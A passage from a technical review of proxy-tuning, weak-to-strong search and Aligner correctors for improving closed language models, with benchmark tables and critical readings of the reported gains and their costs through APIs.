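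The table leaves out two of the five chat measures because PGR has no useful value for them. On a test of toxic output, the small chat model and the ceiling both scored a perfect zero. On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, the proxy-tuned model beat the ceiling by 85.1 to 79.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct fine-tuning can damage a model's knowledge and that proxy-tuning preserves it. That may be part of the reason, but preserving the large model's knowledge can't explain why the small chat model also beat the ceiling, with 81.3.

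### Why trivia transfers better than code

It helps to rearrange the formula:

s_combined = s_tuned + (s_strong − s_untuned)

Proxy-tuning amounts to taking the small tuned model's logits and adding the difference between the large and small untuned models' logits. That difference is what the larger model's pretraining contributes, so proxy-tuning can beat the small tuned model only where that contribution is useful.

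Proxy-tuning is useful for trivia because a larger base model stores more facts. TriviaQA counts an answer only if it exactly matches an accepted one, so a base model can contain the right fact and still be marked wrong for its phrasing. The small model helps the large model give its facts in the right format, which is nearly pure elicitation in the sense used earlier.

For code, fine-tuning taught the models a lot of new material. Meta had trained its code models on a large amount of extra programming text, and the ceiling is a 70-billion-weight model with the same extra training. An ordinary 70-billion-weight model never learned that material, so shifting its probabilities can't bring it out. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger-scale general pretraining adds little once a small model has specialized in a domain.

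Maths falls in between. In the chat experiments, proxy-tuning changed the left-hand side of equations, which sets up the calculation, more than twice as much as the right-hand side, which gives the result. This fits the idea that the small pair mostly passes on a way of approaching problems. A pair trained specifically on maths problems had a PGR of 49%, compared with 31% for the chat pair.

The explanation isn't complete, though. On TriviaQA, the 13-billion-weight model scored 59.5 when fine-tuned directly, so it could answer more questions correctly than the small model, which scored 55.8. Proxy-tuning reached only 55.9, a PGR of about 3%. The difference between two base models of similar size may be too noisy to help much.

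### Choosing the strength of the guidance

Liu and colleagues left α at 1 in their main experiments. When they varied it on TruthfulQA, stronger guidance made answers steadily more truthful, but answers were most informative at α = 0.4. Too much guidance made the model decline to answer.

In *On Giant's Shoulders*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that one fixed α can't be right for every token. A maths model should have more influence while the strong model is setting up a calculation than while it is recalling a fact. Their method, dynamic logit fusion, searches at each token for the α that moves the strong model's distribution about as far, in KL divergence, as fine-tuning moved the small model's.

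With a seven-billion-weight model guiding Llama 2 13B, the average scores over five tasks were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untouched strong model | 29.93 |
| Small tuned model | 44.13 |
| Proxy-tuning, α = 1 | 44.43 |
| Dynamic logit fusion | 46.09 |
| Ceiling | 47.79 |

PGR is about 8% for ordinary proxy-tuning and 54% for the dynamic version, a real improvement. Fan and colleagues report that their method closes 96.4% of the gap, but that figure is 46.09 divided by 47.79. By the same calculation, the untouched model would already close 63% of the gap.

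The size of the small model matters a lot. When Fan and colleagues used a pair with only 1.1 billion weights, proxy-tuning lowered the strong model's score on TruthfulQA from 46.1 to 31.5, and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 51.3 to 39.9. Dynamic logit fusion made both drops smaller, but the model still scored lower than it did with no guidance.

### GPT-3.5 and the limits of its API

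Liu and colleagues also tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, a model that was actually closed. Its training data reportedly stopped in September 2021, and they wanted it to answer questions about later news. They took 3,531 multiple-choice questions from news sites, found ten articles online for each question, and trained Llama 2 7B further on those articles. The trained and untrained versions of Llama formed the pair used to shift GPT-3.5's probabilities.

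The API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. This was enough for multiple choice, where the only tokens that matter are A, B, C and D. The team dropped the 1.8% of questions where none of the four letters was among the top five.

Training raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%, and proxy-tuning raised GPT-3.5's from 54.2% to 56.5%. GPT-3.5's gain is small but statistically significant, even though the small model guiding it was much worse at the task. Using a weaker model to guide a stronger one is the situation that matters most for closed models. The team didn't measure a ceiling, so neither ratio can be calculated.

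However, the test conditions favoured proxy-tuning. The small model trained on articles chosen to match the test questions, and anyone who has those articles could paste them into GPT-3.5's prompt instead. Liu and colleagues don't report results for that baseline, which would probably be hard to beat.

Proxy-tuning couldn't produce longer answers with GPT-3.5 because the API always began a new reply. Proxy-tuning picks each token from the combined probabilities, then needs the strong model to treat that token as part of its own unfinished answer and give probabilities for the next one. The older completions interface could continue an unfinished answer, so DExperts was able to guide GPT-3 Ada over several tokens.

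Even with such an interface, a 300-token answer would take 300 calls. Using logit bias, where the provider adds the biases to the model's logits, wouldn't reduce that number, because each request applies one list of biases to the entire reply and proxy-tuning needs a new list for every token.

Proxy-tuning is also harder when an API returns only the top five or 20 log-probabilities, because the token it needs to promote may not be on the list. In the single-task maths experiments, the small model had learned to put four hash symbols before its final answer, and more than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned models' answers did the same. The small model's guidance had made a very unlikely token the most likely one.

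The Llama 2 results may also not carry over to commercial models. Proxy-tuning with the chat pair made a base model follow instructions, but the models that companies now sell already do this. A customer would use proxy-tuning to add a specialism or recent knowledge, so the code and news experiments are a better guide than the average of 88%.

### Models with different vocabularies

The formula adds logits token by token, so all three models must divide text into the same tokens. OpenAI publishes the vocabularies of some closed models, but there may be no small model that uses the same vocabulary.

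*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gets round this by converting every model's predictions to bytes, small units of stored text that are usually one letter each in English. The method finds the token sequences that could produce the text so far. For each possible next byte, it then adds up the probabilities of the sequences that continue with that byte. Once all three models predict bytes, the proxy-tuning formula applies as before.

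They guided Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, with a one-billion-weight pair from OLMo 2, a different family of open models:

| Test | Small tuned | Untouched strong | Proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (the same school maths problems) | 51.9 | 55.3 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 35.2 | 27.8 | 59.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 33.5 | 0.9 | 33.5 |

The maths result is one of the best reported for proxy-tuning, more than 20 points above either model alone. The MMLU gain is harder to interpret, because 27.8% is barely better than guessing on a test with four options, and a different prompt might have raised the base model's score a lot. On open-ended requests, the large model added nothing. Hayase and colleagues report no ceiling.

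The byte method makes the access problem worse. It needs the strong model's probabilities for many tokens, including unlikely ones. It also writes one byte at a time, and a typical English token is four or five letters long, so an answer takes several times as many steps. The experiments used only open models.

### Training the small model to work with the strong one

In ordinary proxy-tuning, the small model is trained alone and combined with the strong model only when the system is in use. *CPT* (2024) introduced consistent proxy tuning, which trains the small model as part of the combination. Each training step computes the loss from the combined logits and updates only the small model's weights. Training can then focus on correcting the strong model's errors. However, this makes training more expensive, because it needs the strong model's logits for every training example.

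Xie and colleagues reduce the number of calls by predicting most of those logits. They first pick about 1% of the training examples, skipping any that closely resemble one already chosen, and send these to the strong model. They then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from known ones nearby and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. During training, they use these estimates in place of the strong model's logits and call the strong model only when the uncertainty is high.

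Their tests on open models covered 11 classification and question-answering tasks, with these average accuracies:

| Method | Llama 2, 7B guiding 13B | Qwen3, 8B guiding 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched strong model | 55.9 | 84.9 |
| Small tuned model | 85.3 | 90.8 |
| Ordinary proxy-tuning | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Consistent proxy tuning | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| Gaussian-process version | 86.9 | 92.1 |
| Ceiling | 88.6 | 92.6 |

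The Gaussian-process version does slightly better than consistent proxy tuning with less than 2% of the calls. Its PGR is about 47% for Llama 2 and 74% for Qwen3, though the Qwen3 figure is computed from a gap of less than two points.

Xie and colleagues also tested it on Qwen-Plus, a closed model from Alibaba whose API returned the top five log-probabilities. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which needs only a "yes" or "no". Training called Qwen-Plus for 31 of the 2,490 training examples. With a pair of 14-billion-weight models, accuracy rose from 90.91% to 93.45%. Putting ten solved examples in Qwen-Plus's prompt instead gave 91.64%.

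The test had 275 questions, so the gain over the untouched model was seven more correct answers. The tuned 14-billion-weight model scored 92.36% on its own, three answers fewer than the combination. With a 1.7-billion-weight pair, the gain was one answer. The 31 calls cover only the training, and the finished system still calls Qwen-Plus for every question. This is decent evidence that the method can run on a real closed API, but weak evidence that anyone would benefit from using it.

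### When the combination is worse than either model

In the Qwen3 results, ordinary proxy-tuning averaged 84.0%, below the small tuned model and slightly below the unmodified strong model.

Suppose, for example, that the right answer is "yes" and the strong model gives it a probability of 60%. The small model was overconfident before fine-tuning, at 80%, and fine-tuning lowered this to a more reasonable 60%. Both the strong model and the tuned small model would choose "yes". But fine-tuning multiplied the small model's probability of "yes" by 0.75 and doubled its probability of "no". When the formula applies the same correction to the strong model, which was never overconfident, "no" rises from 40% to 64% and becomes the chosen answer.

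*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* (2026) reports the same kind of failure when the two models' pretrained knowledge differs significantly. The paper's method uses a third, intermediate model to guide the small model's fine-tuning, so training requires no access to the strong model. Compared with ordinary proxy-tuning, this improved accuracy by up to 5% and lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 6 points. Both figures are best cases, and ordinary proxy-tuning can perform worse than the untouched strong model, so they don't establish that the new method outperforms that model.

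This failure is a particular concern for closed models because a customer can't find out what data the provider used, and so can't easily choose a small model with similar knowledge. The practical safeguard is to compare the combination with each model alone on questions with known answers.

*KnowProxy* (2026) uses the strong model's text instead of its probabilities. It prompts the strong model to write out relevant knowledge and reasoning, then trains a small model to turn that text into answers for the task. This needs only black-box access, but the small model gives the final answer, which limits the system on tasks where the small model can't make good use of what it reads. Weak-to-strong search keeps the tuned and untuned pair, but uses them to choose among passages that the strong model has already written.

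## Weak-to-strong search, which selects among the closed model's outputs

Weak-to-strong search leaves the strong model's probabilities alone and uses small models to choose among texts that the strong model has written. The simplest method of this kind is best-of-N sampling. The user asks the strong model the same question N times, scores each answer, and keeps the one with the highest score:

chosen answer = the y_i with the largest r(x, y_i), for i = 1, …, N

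Here x is the question, y_i is the i-th answer, and r is the scorer, often a small reward model. Best-of-N needs only black-box access to the strong model and doesn't train it further, so developers can add it to almost any model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. The small model only has to recognize a good answer, which it may not be able to write itself.

### Turning a tuned and untuned pair into a score

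Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, build the scorer from a tuned and untuned pair, so nobody has to train a separate one. They start from the reward that emulated fine-tuning recovers from such a pair, this time including the term with Z(x):

r(x, y) = β · log(π_tuned(y|x) / π_untuned(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Selection doesn't need Z(x), because it is the same for every answer to a given question and so can't change their order. The positive constant β can't change the order either, which leaves:

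score(x, y) = log π_tuned(y|x) − log π_untuned(y|x)

The score is the answer's log-probability under the tuned small model minus its log-probability under the untuned one. If these are −42 and −45, the score is 3, which means that tuning made the small model about 20 times more likely to write that answer. The small models take the answer as ordinary text and can use their own tokenizers, so the strong model can have any vocabulary.

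The score also works on unfinished answers. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) proved this using the ratio of the tuned to the untuned probability, without the logarithm. An opening's ratio equals the average ratio of all the complete answers that begin that way, weighted by how often the untuned small model would write each one. If the untuned model would finish an opening in two equally likely ways, with ratios of 3 and 1, the opening has a ratio of 2. A high score midway therefore predicts a good ending if the small model writes it. But the strong model writes the actual ending, so an opening that only the strong model could finish well may score badly.

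### Searching in chunks

Zhou and colleagues propose chunk-level beam search, which uses these midway scores to drop bad answers early. Its three settings are the number of partial answers it keeps (the beam width, W), the number of continuations it samples for each (K), and the length of each continuation in tokens (L).

1. Start with W empty answers.
2. Have the strong model write K continuations of L tokens for each partial answer, which gives W × K candidates.
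3. Score each candidate, from its first word, with the small pair, and keep the W best.
4. Repeat until all the kept answers are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate one round with a film review, where W and K are both 2:

| Partial answer | Continuation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| My wife and I really | hate the boring plot | 0.8 |
| My wife and I really | like the fun story | 5.1 |
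| My wife and I indeed | found it too long | 0.4 |
| My wife and I indeed | liked the nice play | 4.7 |

The search keeps the candidates that scored 5.1 and 4.7, and the strong model continues both. Here one comes from each opening, but both could have come from the same opening.

Best-of-N is the special case where W is 1, K is N and the chunks are infinitely long, so the strong model writes N complete answers and the search keeps the best. At the other extreme, one-token chunks with every token in the vocabulary as a continuation give ordinary beam search. Zhou and colleagues avoid that extreme because sampling only a few continuations keeps the text close to what the strong model would normally write. The sampling serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in emulated fine-tuning.

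### GPT-2 as a guide

In the first experiments, a pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million weights guided models 6 to 65 times larger on two tasks, writing positive continuations of film reviews and summarizing Reddit posts. For each task, a separate reward model, used in place of a human, labelled the comparisons that the small model learned from and graded the results. The search used W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5.

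| Strong model | Sentiment, untouched | Sentiment, search | Summaries, untouched | Summaries, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 2.13 | 4.84 | −1.70 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.77 | 4.52 | −0.87 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.86 | 4.05 | 0.65 | 1.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.92 | 4.20 | 1.14 | 2.01 |

The sentiment score is the logarithm of the odds a classifier gives that a review is positive. For Llama 2 7B, those odds improved from about 6 to 1 to about 57 to 1. However, the tuned GPT-2 scored about 4.6 on its own, so in three of the four rows the small model did better alone than with the large one.

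The summaries are better evidence because all the untouched models except GPT-2 Large already summarized better than the tuned GPT-2, and guidance from that model still improved them, nearly to the level of direct fine-tuning.

The settings matter a lot. For GPT-2 XL's summaries, two settings that both sample 16 continuations per round scored very differently: −0.20 with W = 1 and K = 16, and 1.01 with W = 8 and K = 2. For sentiment, keeping one answer and sampling many continuations worked about as well as any other setting. A user would need some graded examples to choose the settings.

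### Chat replies judged by GPT-4 Turbo

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 open-ended requests. GPT-4 Turbo compares each reply with one of its own, and the tested model's score is its win rate, adjusted so that length alone gives no advantage. Zhou and colleagues guided five instruction-tuned models with Zephyr 7B (13.2% win rate) and its untuned version (7.5%). Best-of-N and the search used equal numbers of samples.

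| Strong model | Untouched | Best-of-N | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct (closed) | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 |

The search raised Llama 3 70B's win rate to 39.1% and GPT-3.5's to 19.8% when guided by a different pair, the Tulu 2 models, which scored only 9.5% and 9.0% themselves. Guides far worse than the strong model could evidently still improve its replies. Emulated fine-tuning, which could run only on the two Llama 2 models, left their win rates roughly unchanged or slightly lower.

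With the Zephyr pair, best-of-4 accounts for 3.6 points of the closed model's 4.1-point improvement. Zhou and colleagues write that the search significantly outperformed best-of-N on GPT-3.5, but that claim seems too strong. Before the length adjustment, the two win rates were 12.61% and 12.51%, a difference of less than one reply in 805.

A win rate also isn't a direct measure of capability. GPT-4 Turbo may prefer a reply for its clearer layout or friendlier tone, even if the strong model solves no new problems. With Zephyr as the guide, two separate reward models also scored the search's replies highest, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge, but those models predict preferences too. Zhou and colleagues had no practical way to tune the large models exactly as the guides' developers had tuned the small ones, so there is no ceiling and neither ratio can be calculated. They leave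 open whether the search helps on tasks with correct answers.

### Tasks with correct answers

Yuan and colleagues answered part of that question experimentally. They trained a Llama model with eight billion weights on 33,000 maths problems, each with eight solutions they had marked right or wrong. They then applied the same log-ratio score to each step of the solutions from Llama 3.1 70B to choose among them. On a test of 500 maths problems, accuracy rose from 63.2% with a single answer to 71.8% when the scorer chose from four. The scorer solved only 25.8% of the problems on its own, so a model can pick out right answers to many problems it can't solve.

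The labels were correct, though, so the weak model passed on accurate supervision. In a control experiment more relevant to weak supervision, Yuan and colleagues had the original small model, with no extra maths training, choose answers by its own log-probability alone. That raised accuracy to 71.0% with best-of-16, so most of the gain on the 70-billion-weight model didn't depend on the new labels. Two of the four main versions of the trained scorer did no better on average than majority voting, which needs no scorer and picks the most common final answer.

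The adapter from Sun and colleagues is a learned scorer that works sentence by sentence. Each training example groups one good answer with others from the current system, and the adapter learns to score the good one highest. If training were perfect, its score would be the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the target data and its probability under the strong model. Unlike the score from a tuned and untuned pair, which measures how tuning changed a small model, the adapter's score measures how the strong model's own output differs from what the user wants. The adapter therefore has to be trained on fresh samples from the strong model.

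The table gives its best results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning as the ceiling:

| Test | Untouched | With adapter | Hosted fine-tuning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps) | 66.6 | 72.3 | 76.9 | 55% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.5 | 74.3 | 69.9 | 279% |
| TruthfulQA | 77.0 | 83.6 | 95.0 | 37% |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 72.9 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 107% |

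The GSM8K figure mostly shows that hosted fine-tuning was a poor ceiling, since fine-tuning gained only 2.4 points. PGR isn't available because the adapter can only score answers, not write them. These results came from combining correct answers with GPT-4's choices. GPT-4's choices alone gave gains of 3.3 to 6.0 points, but GPT-4 was stronger than the model it was used to improve.

Sun and colleagues also tested Mixtral, an open model whose weights they could train. On StrategyQA, the adapter raised Mixtral's accuracy from 59.9% to 66.1%, while LoRA with the same number of trained weights reached 73.8%. Their baseline in all these tests is a single answer from the strong model. Majority voting over several answers would be a fairer comparison, since the adapter also chooses among several.

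### The cost of searching through an API

The strong model accounts for most of the computing time. When Yuan and colleagues selected among Llama 3.1 70B's answers, scoring the answers with two 8-billion-parameter models added 22% to the time spent generating them.

Searching through an API adds overhead mainly because the provider doesn't keep the model's working state between calls, so the user has to resend the prompt and the partial answer for every chunk. Zhou and colleagues therefore used 100-token chunks with GPT-3.5, compared with 30-token chunks for the open models on the same benchmark.

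Suppose the prompt is 200 tokens, the answer is 600, W and K are both 2, and each call returns both continuations of one partial answer:

| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 1 | 200 | 2,400 |
| Search, 100-token chunks | 12 | 5,400 | 2,400 |
| Search, 5-token chunks | 240 | 119,400 | 2,400 |

Discounts for recently processed text would reduce input costs, but the rounds still have to run one after another, so the user waits longer.

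Chunk-level search also requires an API that can continue a partial answer, which many of the newest closed models don't offer. Where that is impossible, the user can only select among whole answers. Sun and colleagues measured what this loses, with prices per thousand questions:

| Method | StrategyQA | Price | GSM8K | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6 | $0.41 | 67.5 | $1.22 |
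| Adapter, whole answers | 69.9 | $2.20 | 71.1 | $3.10 |
| Adapter, sentence by sentence | 71.6 | $5.37 | 74.3 | $12.46 |
| Hosted fine-tuning | 76.9 | $7.50 | 69.9 | $28.30 |

Selecting whole answers kept 65% of the full search's gain on StrategyQA and 53% on GSM8K, at less than half the price. For most current closed models, best-of-N is the version of weak-to-strong search worth trying first.

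### Returning to discarded branches

*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces beam search, which can't recover a partial answer after dropping it, with Monte Carlo tree search, which stores every partial answer in a tree and can return to any unfinished one. In each round, the method picks a promising partial answer, has the strong model extend it in several ways, scores the extensions with the small pair, and passes the best score back up the tree. At the end, it compares complete answers from the best branches.

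To pick where to go next, it computes this for each partial answer s:

R(s) + c · P(s) · √N(parent) / (1 + N(s)) · (1 + w · H(s))

R is the best score found so far on that branch, P is the strong model's probability for the latest chunk, and N counts visits. H is the entropy of the strong model's next-token distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The constants c and w control how much the search explores. P and H come from the strong model's probabilities, so the method needs grey-box access.

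Ding and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiments with newer strong models. The table gives some of the summarization scores from the appendix to *W2S-AlignTree*, where the tuned GPT-2 itself scored 0.12:

| Strong model | Untouched | Best-of-16 | Chunk-level search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 2.14 | 1.81 | 1.33 | 2.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.39 | 2.26 | 2.42 | 2.46 |
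| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.02 |

Best-of-16 made the summaries worse for three of the eight strong models tested, and chunk-level search made them worse for two. The tree search improved the summaries for all eight, but the comparison somewhat favours it because Ding and colleagues report its best result from several settings and ran chunk-level search with one fixed setting.

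On sentiment, they also fine-tuned five of the strong models directly. Llama 3 8B scored 2.25 without tuning or search, 4.78 with tree search and 4.82 after fine-tuning, so the search closed 98% of the gap between the untuned and fine-tuned models. PGR measures the gap from the tuned GPT-2's score instead, which was 4.09, and comes to 95%. For GPT-2 XL, the search closed 89% of the gap from the untuned model, but the PGR was only 53%.

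The tree search didn't always beat chunk-level search. On open-ended requests, chunk-level search did better when the guide was a one-billion-weight Llama pair. It scored higher for both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with both reward models used as graders. With a half-billion-weight guide, the tree search lowered Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's score from 1.45 to 1.14 on one grader and from 1.12 to 1.04 on the other.

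### Answers the strong model never writes

Selection can fail because none of the samples is right or because the scorer picks a wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the sampling and selection stages separately. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance that N samples include at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so no scorer can help when p is zero. Proxy-tuning doesn't have quite this limit, since it can turn a very unlikely token into the most likely one.

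Searching in chunks relaxes the limit, because the strong model only has to be able to write each chunk, not the whole answer at once. Suppose an answer takes ten chunks and the strong model gets each one right a quarter of the time. It would write the whole answer correctly about once in a million attempts. A search that samples 16 continuations per chunk and uses a perfect scorer would find the correct answer about 90% of the time. This is the best case, because a real scorer makes mistakes at every step.

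The scorer often seems to be the bottleneck. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, cite evidence that the share of tasks with at least one correct sample keeps growing as the number of samples increases by several orders of magnitude. Yet with the best scorer from Yuan and colleagues, the result rose only from 71.8% at N = 4 to 72.2% at N = 64. Papers on selection should report how often at least one candidate was correct, which would show whether sampling or scoring is failing.

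### Over-optimizing a weak scorer

More samples can also make the chosen answer worse, because the strong model has more chances to write something the scorer overrates. One version of Yuan and colleagues' scorer reached 72.6% with best-of-4 but only 67.0% with best-of-16.

Yano and colleagues explain this with the spread of the scores. Suppose right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more. With few samples, the higher average usually wins. With many, the top score comes from the extremes, where wrong answers dominate. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

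N* = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2 · (σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

If the means differ by 1, N* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, but about 3,000 when they differ by only 0.25. A scorer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many samples are safe.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as N grows. A user who has some questions with known answers can therefore find a peak easily. Using several scorers together reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, according to work cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

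Stroebl and colleagues found a similar problem with unit tests, which check whether code works. Even when they ignored the compute used for sampling, the best number of attempts was often below 10 once they included a penalty for wrong code that passed the tests. Passing solutions from stronger models were wrong less often, which is encouraging for weak-to-strong search, where the strong model writes the answers. But a weak model's score is usually a less reliable check than human-written tests.

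Yano and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop sampling without knowing any correct answers. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes the one with the higher average represents the right answers, and estimates N* from both. The method fails if the weak scorer gives wrong answers higher scores on average, which the user can discover only by checking some answers independently.

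## Aligner, which rewrites the closed model's answers

Aligner adds a small model, the corrector, which reads the user's question and the strong model's draft and writes the answer the user sees. Best-of-N, by contrast, can return only answers that the strong model has written. The corrector needs only the draft's text from the strong model, so black-box access is enough. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion weights and applied each to 11 models without retraining.

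### Training a corrector

Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 questions from public datasets and had open models such as Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 Chat answer them. They then gathered corrections, which produced about 50,000 triples of question, draft and corrected answer. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, paid annotators 27% and Llama 2 70B Chat 7%. Drafts that already met the project's guidelines were left unchanged, which may account for the rest. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible and to add no outside information.

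The corrector is a weak model, but it learned mostly from GPT-4 and from people, so its training signal was not weak supervision.

Write x for the question, y_o for the draft, y_c for the correction and μ for the corrector. The training objective is:

minimize −E[log μ(y_c | y_o, x)]

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the draft added to the input. To justify it, Ji and colleagues consider the strong model π and the corrector as one system. The probability that the system produces y_c is a sum over every draft y_k the strong model might write, and a single term can't exceed the whole sum:

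π′(y_c|x) = Σ_k μ(y_c|y_k, x) · π(y_k|x) ≥ μ(y_c|y_o, x) · π(y_o|x)

Taking logarithms and reversing the sign shows that the system's loss is at most −log μ(y_c|y_o, x) − log π(y_o|x). The second term doesn't depend on the corrector, so we can drop it and train the corrector without the strong model's probabilities.

This guarantee is weak for a model like GPT-4. The training drafts came from much less capable models, and GPT-4 would almost never write them, so the second term is very large. Only experiments can show whether the corrector works on GPT-4's own drafts.

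A corrector should also leave good drafts alone. Ji and colleagues therefore trained the corrector to copy drafts unchanged before training it on corrections. This warm-up improved the final results and worked best with 10,000 to 50,000 copying examples. They also found a direction in the corrector's activations that controls how much it edits. Adding or subtracting this direction moved the output between plain copying and heavy rewriting. Users could make this adjustment because they have the corrector's weights.

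Separate correctors predate Aligner. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes one such method, Self-Correction, which trains a corrector on pairs of answers in which the second scores higher than the first. That corrector worked about as well on a larger model as one trained specifically for that model.

### What a percentage improvement means

For each test question, GPT-4 compared the original answer with the corrected one, and human annotators checked its verdicts. The reported improvement is:

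(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties) × 100%

If the corrected answer wins 100 comparisons out of 200, loses 65 and ties 35, the improvement is 17.5%. A slightly better answer counts as much as a much better one, so this doesn't mean the answers became 17.5% more helpful. The zero point is the untouched strong model, but there is no ceiling, so neither PGR nor gap closed can be calculated.

The table gives results for the seven-billion-weight corrector from the final version of the paper. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA each supplied 700 prompts that invite harmful answers.

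| Strong model | BeaverTails, helpful | HarmfulQA, helpful | BeaverTails, harmless | HarmfulQA, harmless | Empathy | Summaries | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.6 | 16.3 | 25.8 | 28.0 | 27.7 | 6.2 | −1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2 | 58.4 | 69.4 | 30.3 | 42.1 | 90.4 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 5.2 | −6.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 95.0 | 70.1 | 9.1 |
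| Alpaca 7B | 34.9 | 38.2 | 47.0 | 70.7 | 99.4 | 78.7 | 11.8 |
| Average of all 11 | 27.6 | 16.1 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 82.5 | 55.2 | 4.0 |

GPT-4 improved by an average of 17.5% in helpfulness and 26.9% in harmlessness across the two sets of harmful prompts. For all 11 models, the average improvements are 21.9% and 23.8%. The paper's abstract instead gives 68.9% for helpfulness, which matches the average of the empathy and summary columns.

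Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from politer and fuller refusals. When a user asked for legal brothels in Tokyo, GPT-4 declined in one short sentence. The 13-billion-weight corrector also declined, but added a paragraph that suggested joining a community group to meet people. The corrector made GPT-4's answers 61% longer and Claude 2's more than three times as long. Claude 2 had the shortest original answers and gained the most in helpfulness on both sets. The corrector shortened Llama 2 70B Chat's answers, and their helpfulness barely changed on one set and fell on the other.

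Length doesn't fully explain the gains, though. On AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, the two-billion-weight corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%. In a blind comparison, people also preferred the corrected answers, by margins close to those from GPT-4's judgments.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4 can revise its own answers. Ji and colleagues tested this with two sets of prompts that asked it to criticize and improve what it had written:

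| Method applied to GPT-4 | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critique prompts | +26.6% | +15.3% |
| Prompts from Constitutional AI (revision guided by written principles) | +20.0% | +9.7% |
| Seven-billion-weight corrector | +17.5% | +26.9% |

The Aligner paper concludes that Aligner beats these baselines on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but with GPT-4 it produced the least helpful answers of the three methods. Asking GPT-4 to try again gave more helpful answers, while Aligner was clearly better at removing harmful content.

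### Rewriting answers and training on them

Rewriting answers as users request them leaves the strong model unchanged. The resources needed to train the corrector don't depend on the strong model's size. Ji and colleagues estimate that direct preference optimization on a 70-billion-weight model would take about 11 times the resources of training the corrector.

Running costs are higher because a second model has to read every draft and write a complete answer, even when it only copies the draft. The user also sees nothing until the strong model has finished. The correctors were trained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, so they would probably need retraining to handle many of the long answers that current models write.

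Paying for a better model may be simpler than adding a corrector. Llama 2 13B Chat with a corrector of the same size did slightly worse than Llama 2 70B Chat on all four measures of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The second use is to fine-tune the strong model on corrected answers, which requires its weights or hosted fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues did this with a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model and the 13-billion-weight corrector, and report improvements of 8.2% in helpfulness and 61.6% in harmlessness. According to the notes to their results, the drafts it corrected came from Alpaca 7B, so the strong model was learning from weak labels, much as in the OpenAI study. Ji and colleagues nonetheless describe the method as a weak model correcting a strong one.

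The large gain in harmlessness is also less impressive than it looks, because the 70-billion-weight model had learned to follow instructions but had little safety training, and a model can become less harmful just by refusing more often. When the team trained a seven-billion-weight model on preferences between drafts and corrections, harmlessness rose by about 60%, but helpfulness fell by 39% with reinforcement learning and by 51% with direct preference optimization.

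### Is correcting easier than answering?

The main objection to Aligner is that a weak corrector may spoil an answer it can't understand. If the strong model solves a problem by an unusual method that a seven-billion-parameter corrector can't follow, the corrector can't reliably tell a clever step from a mistake.

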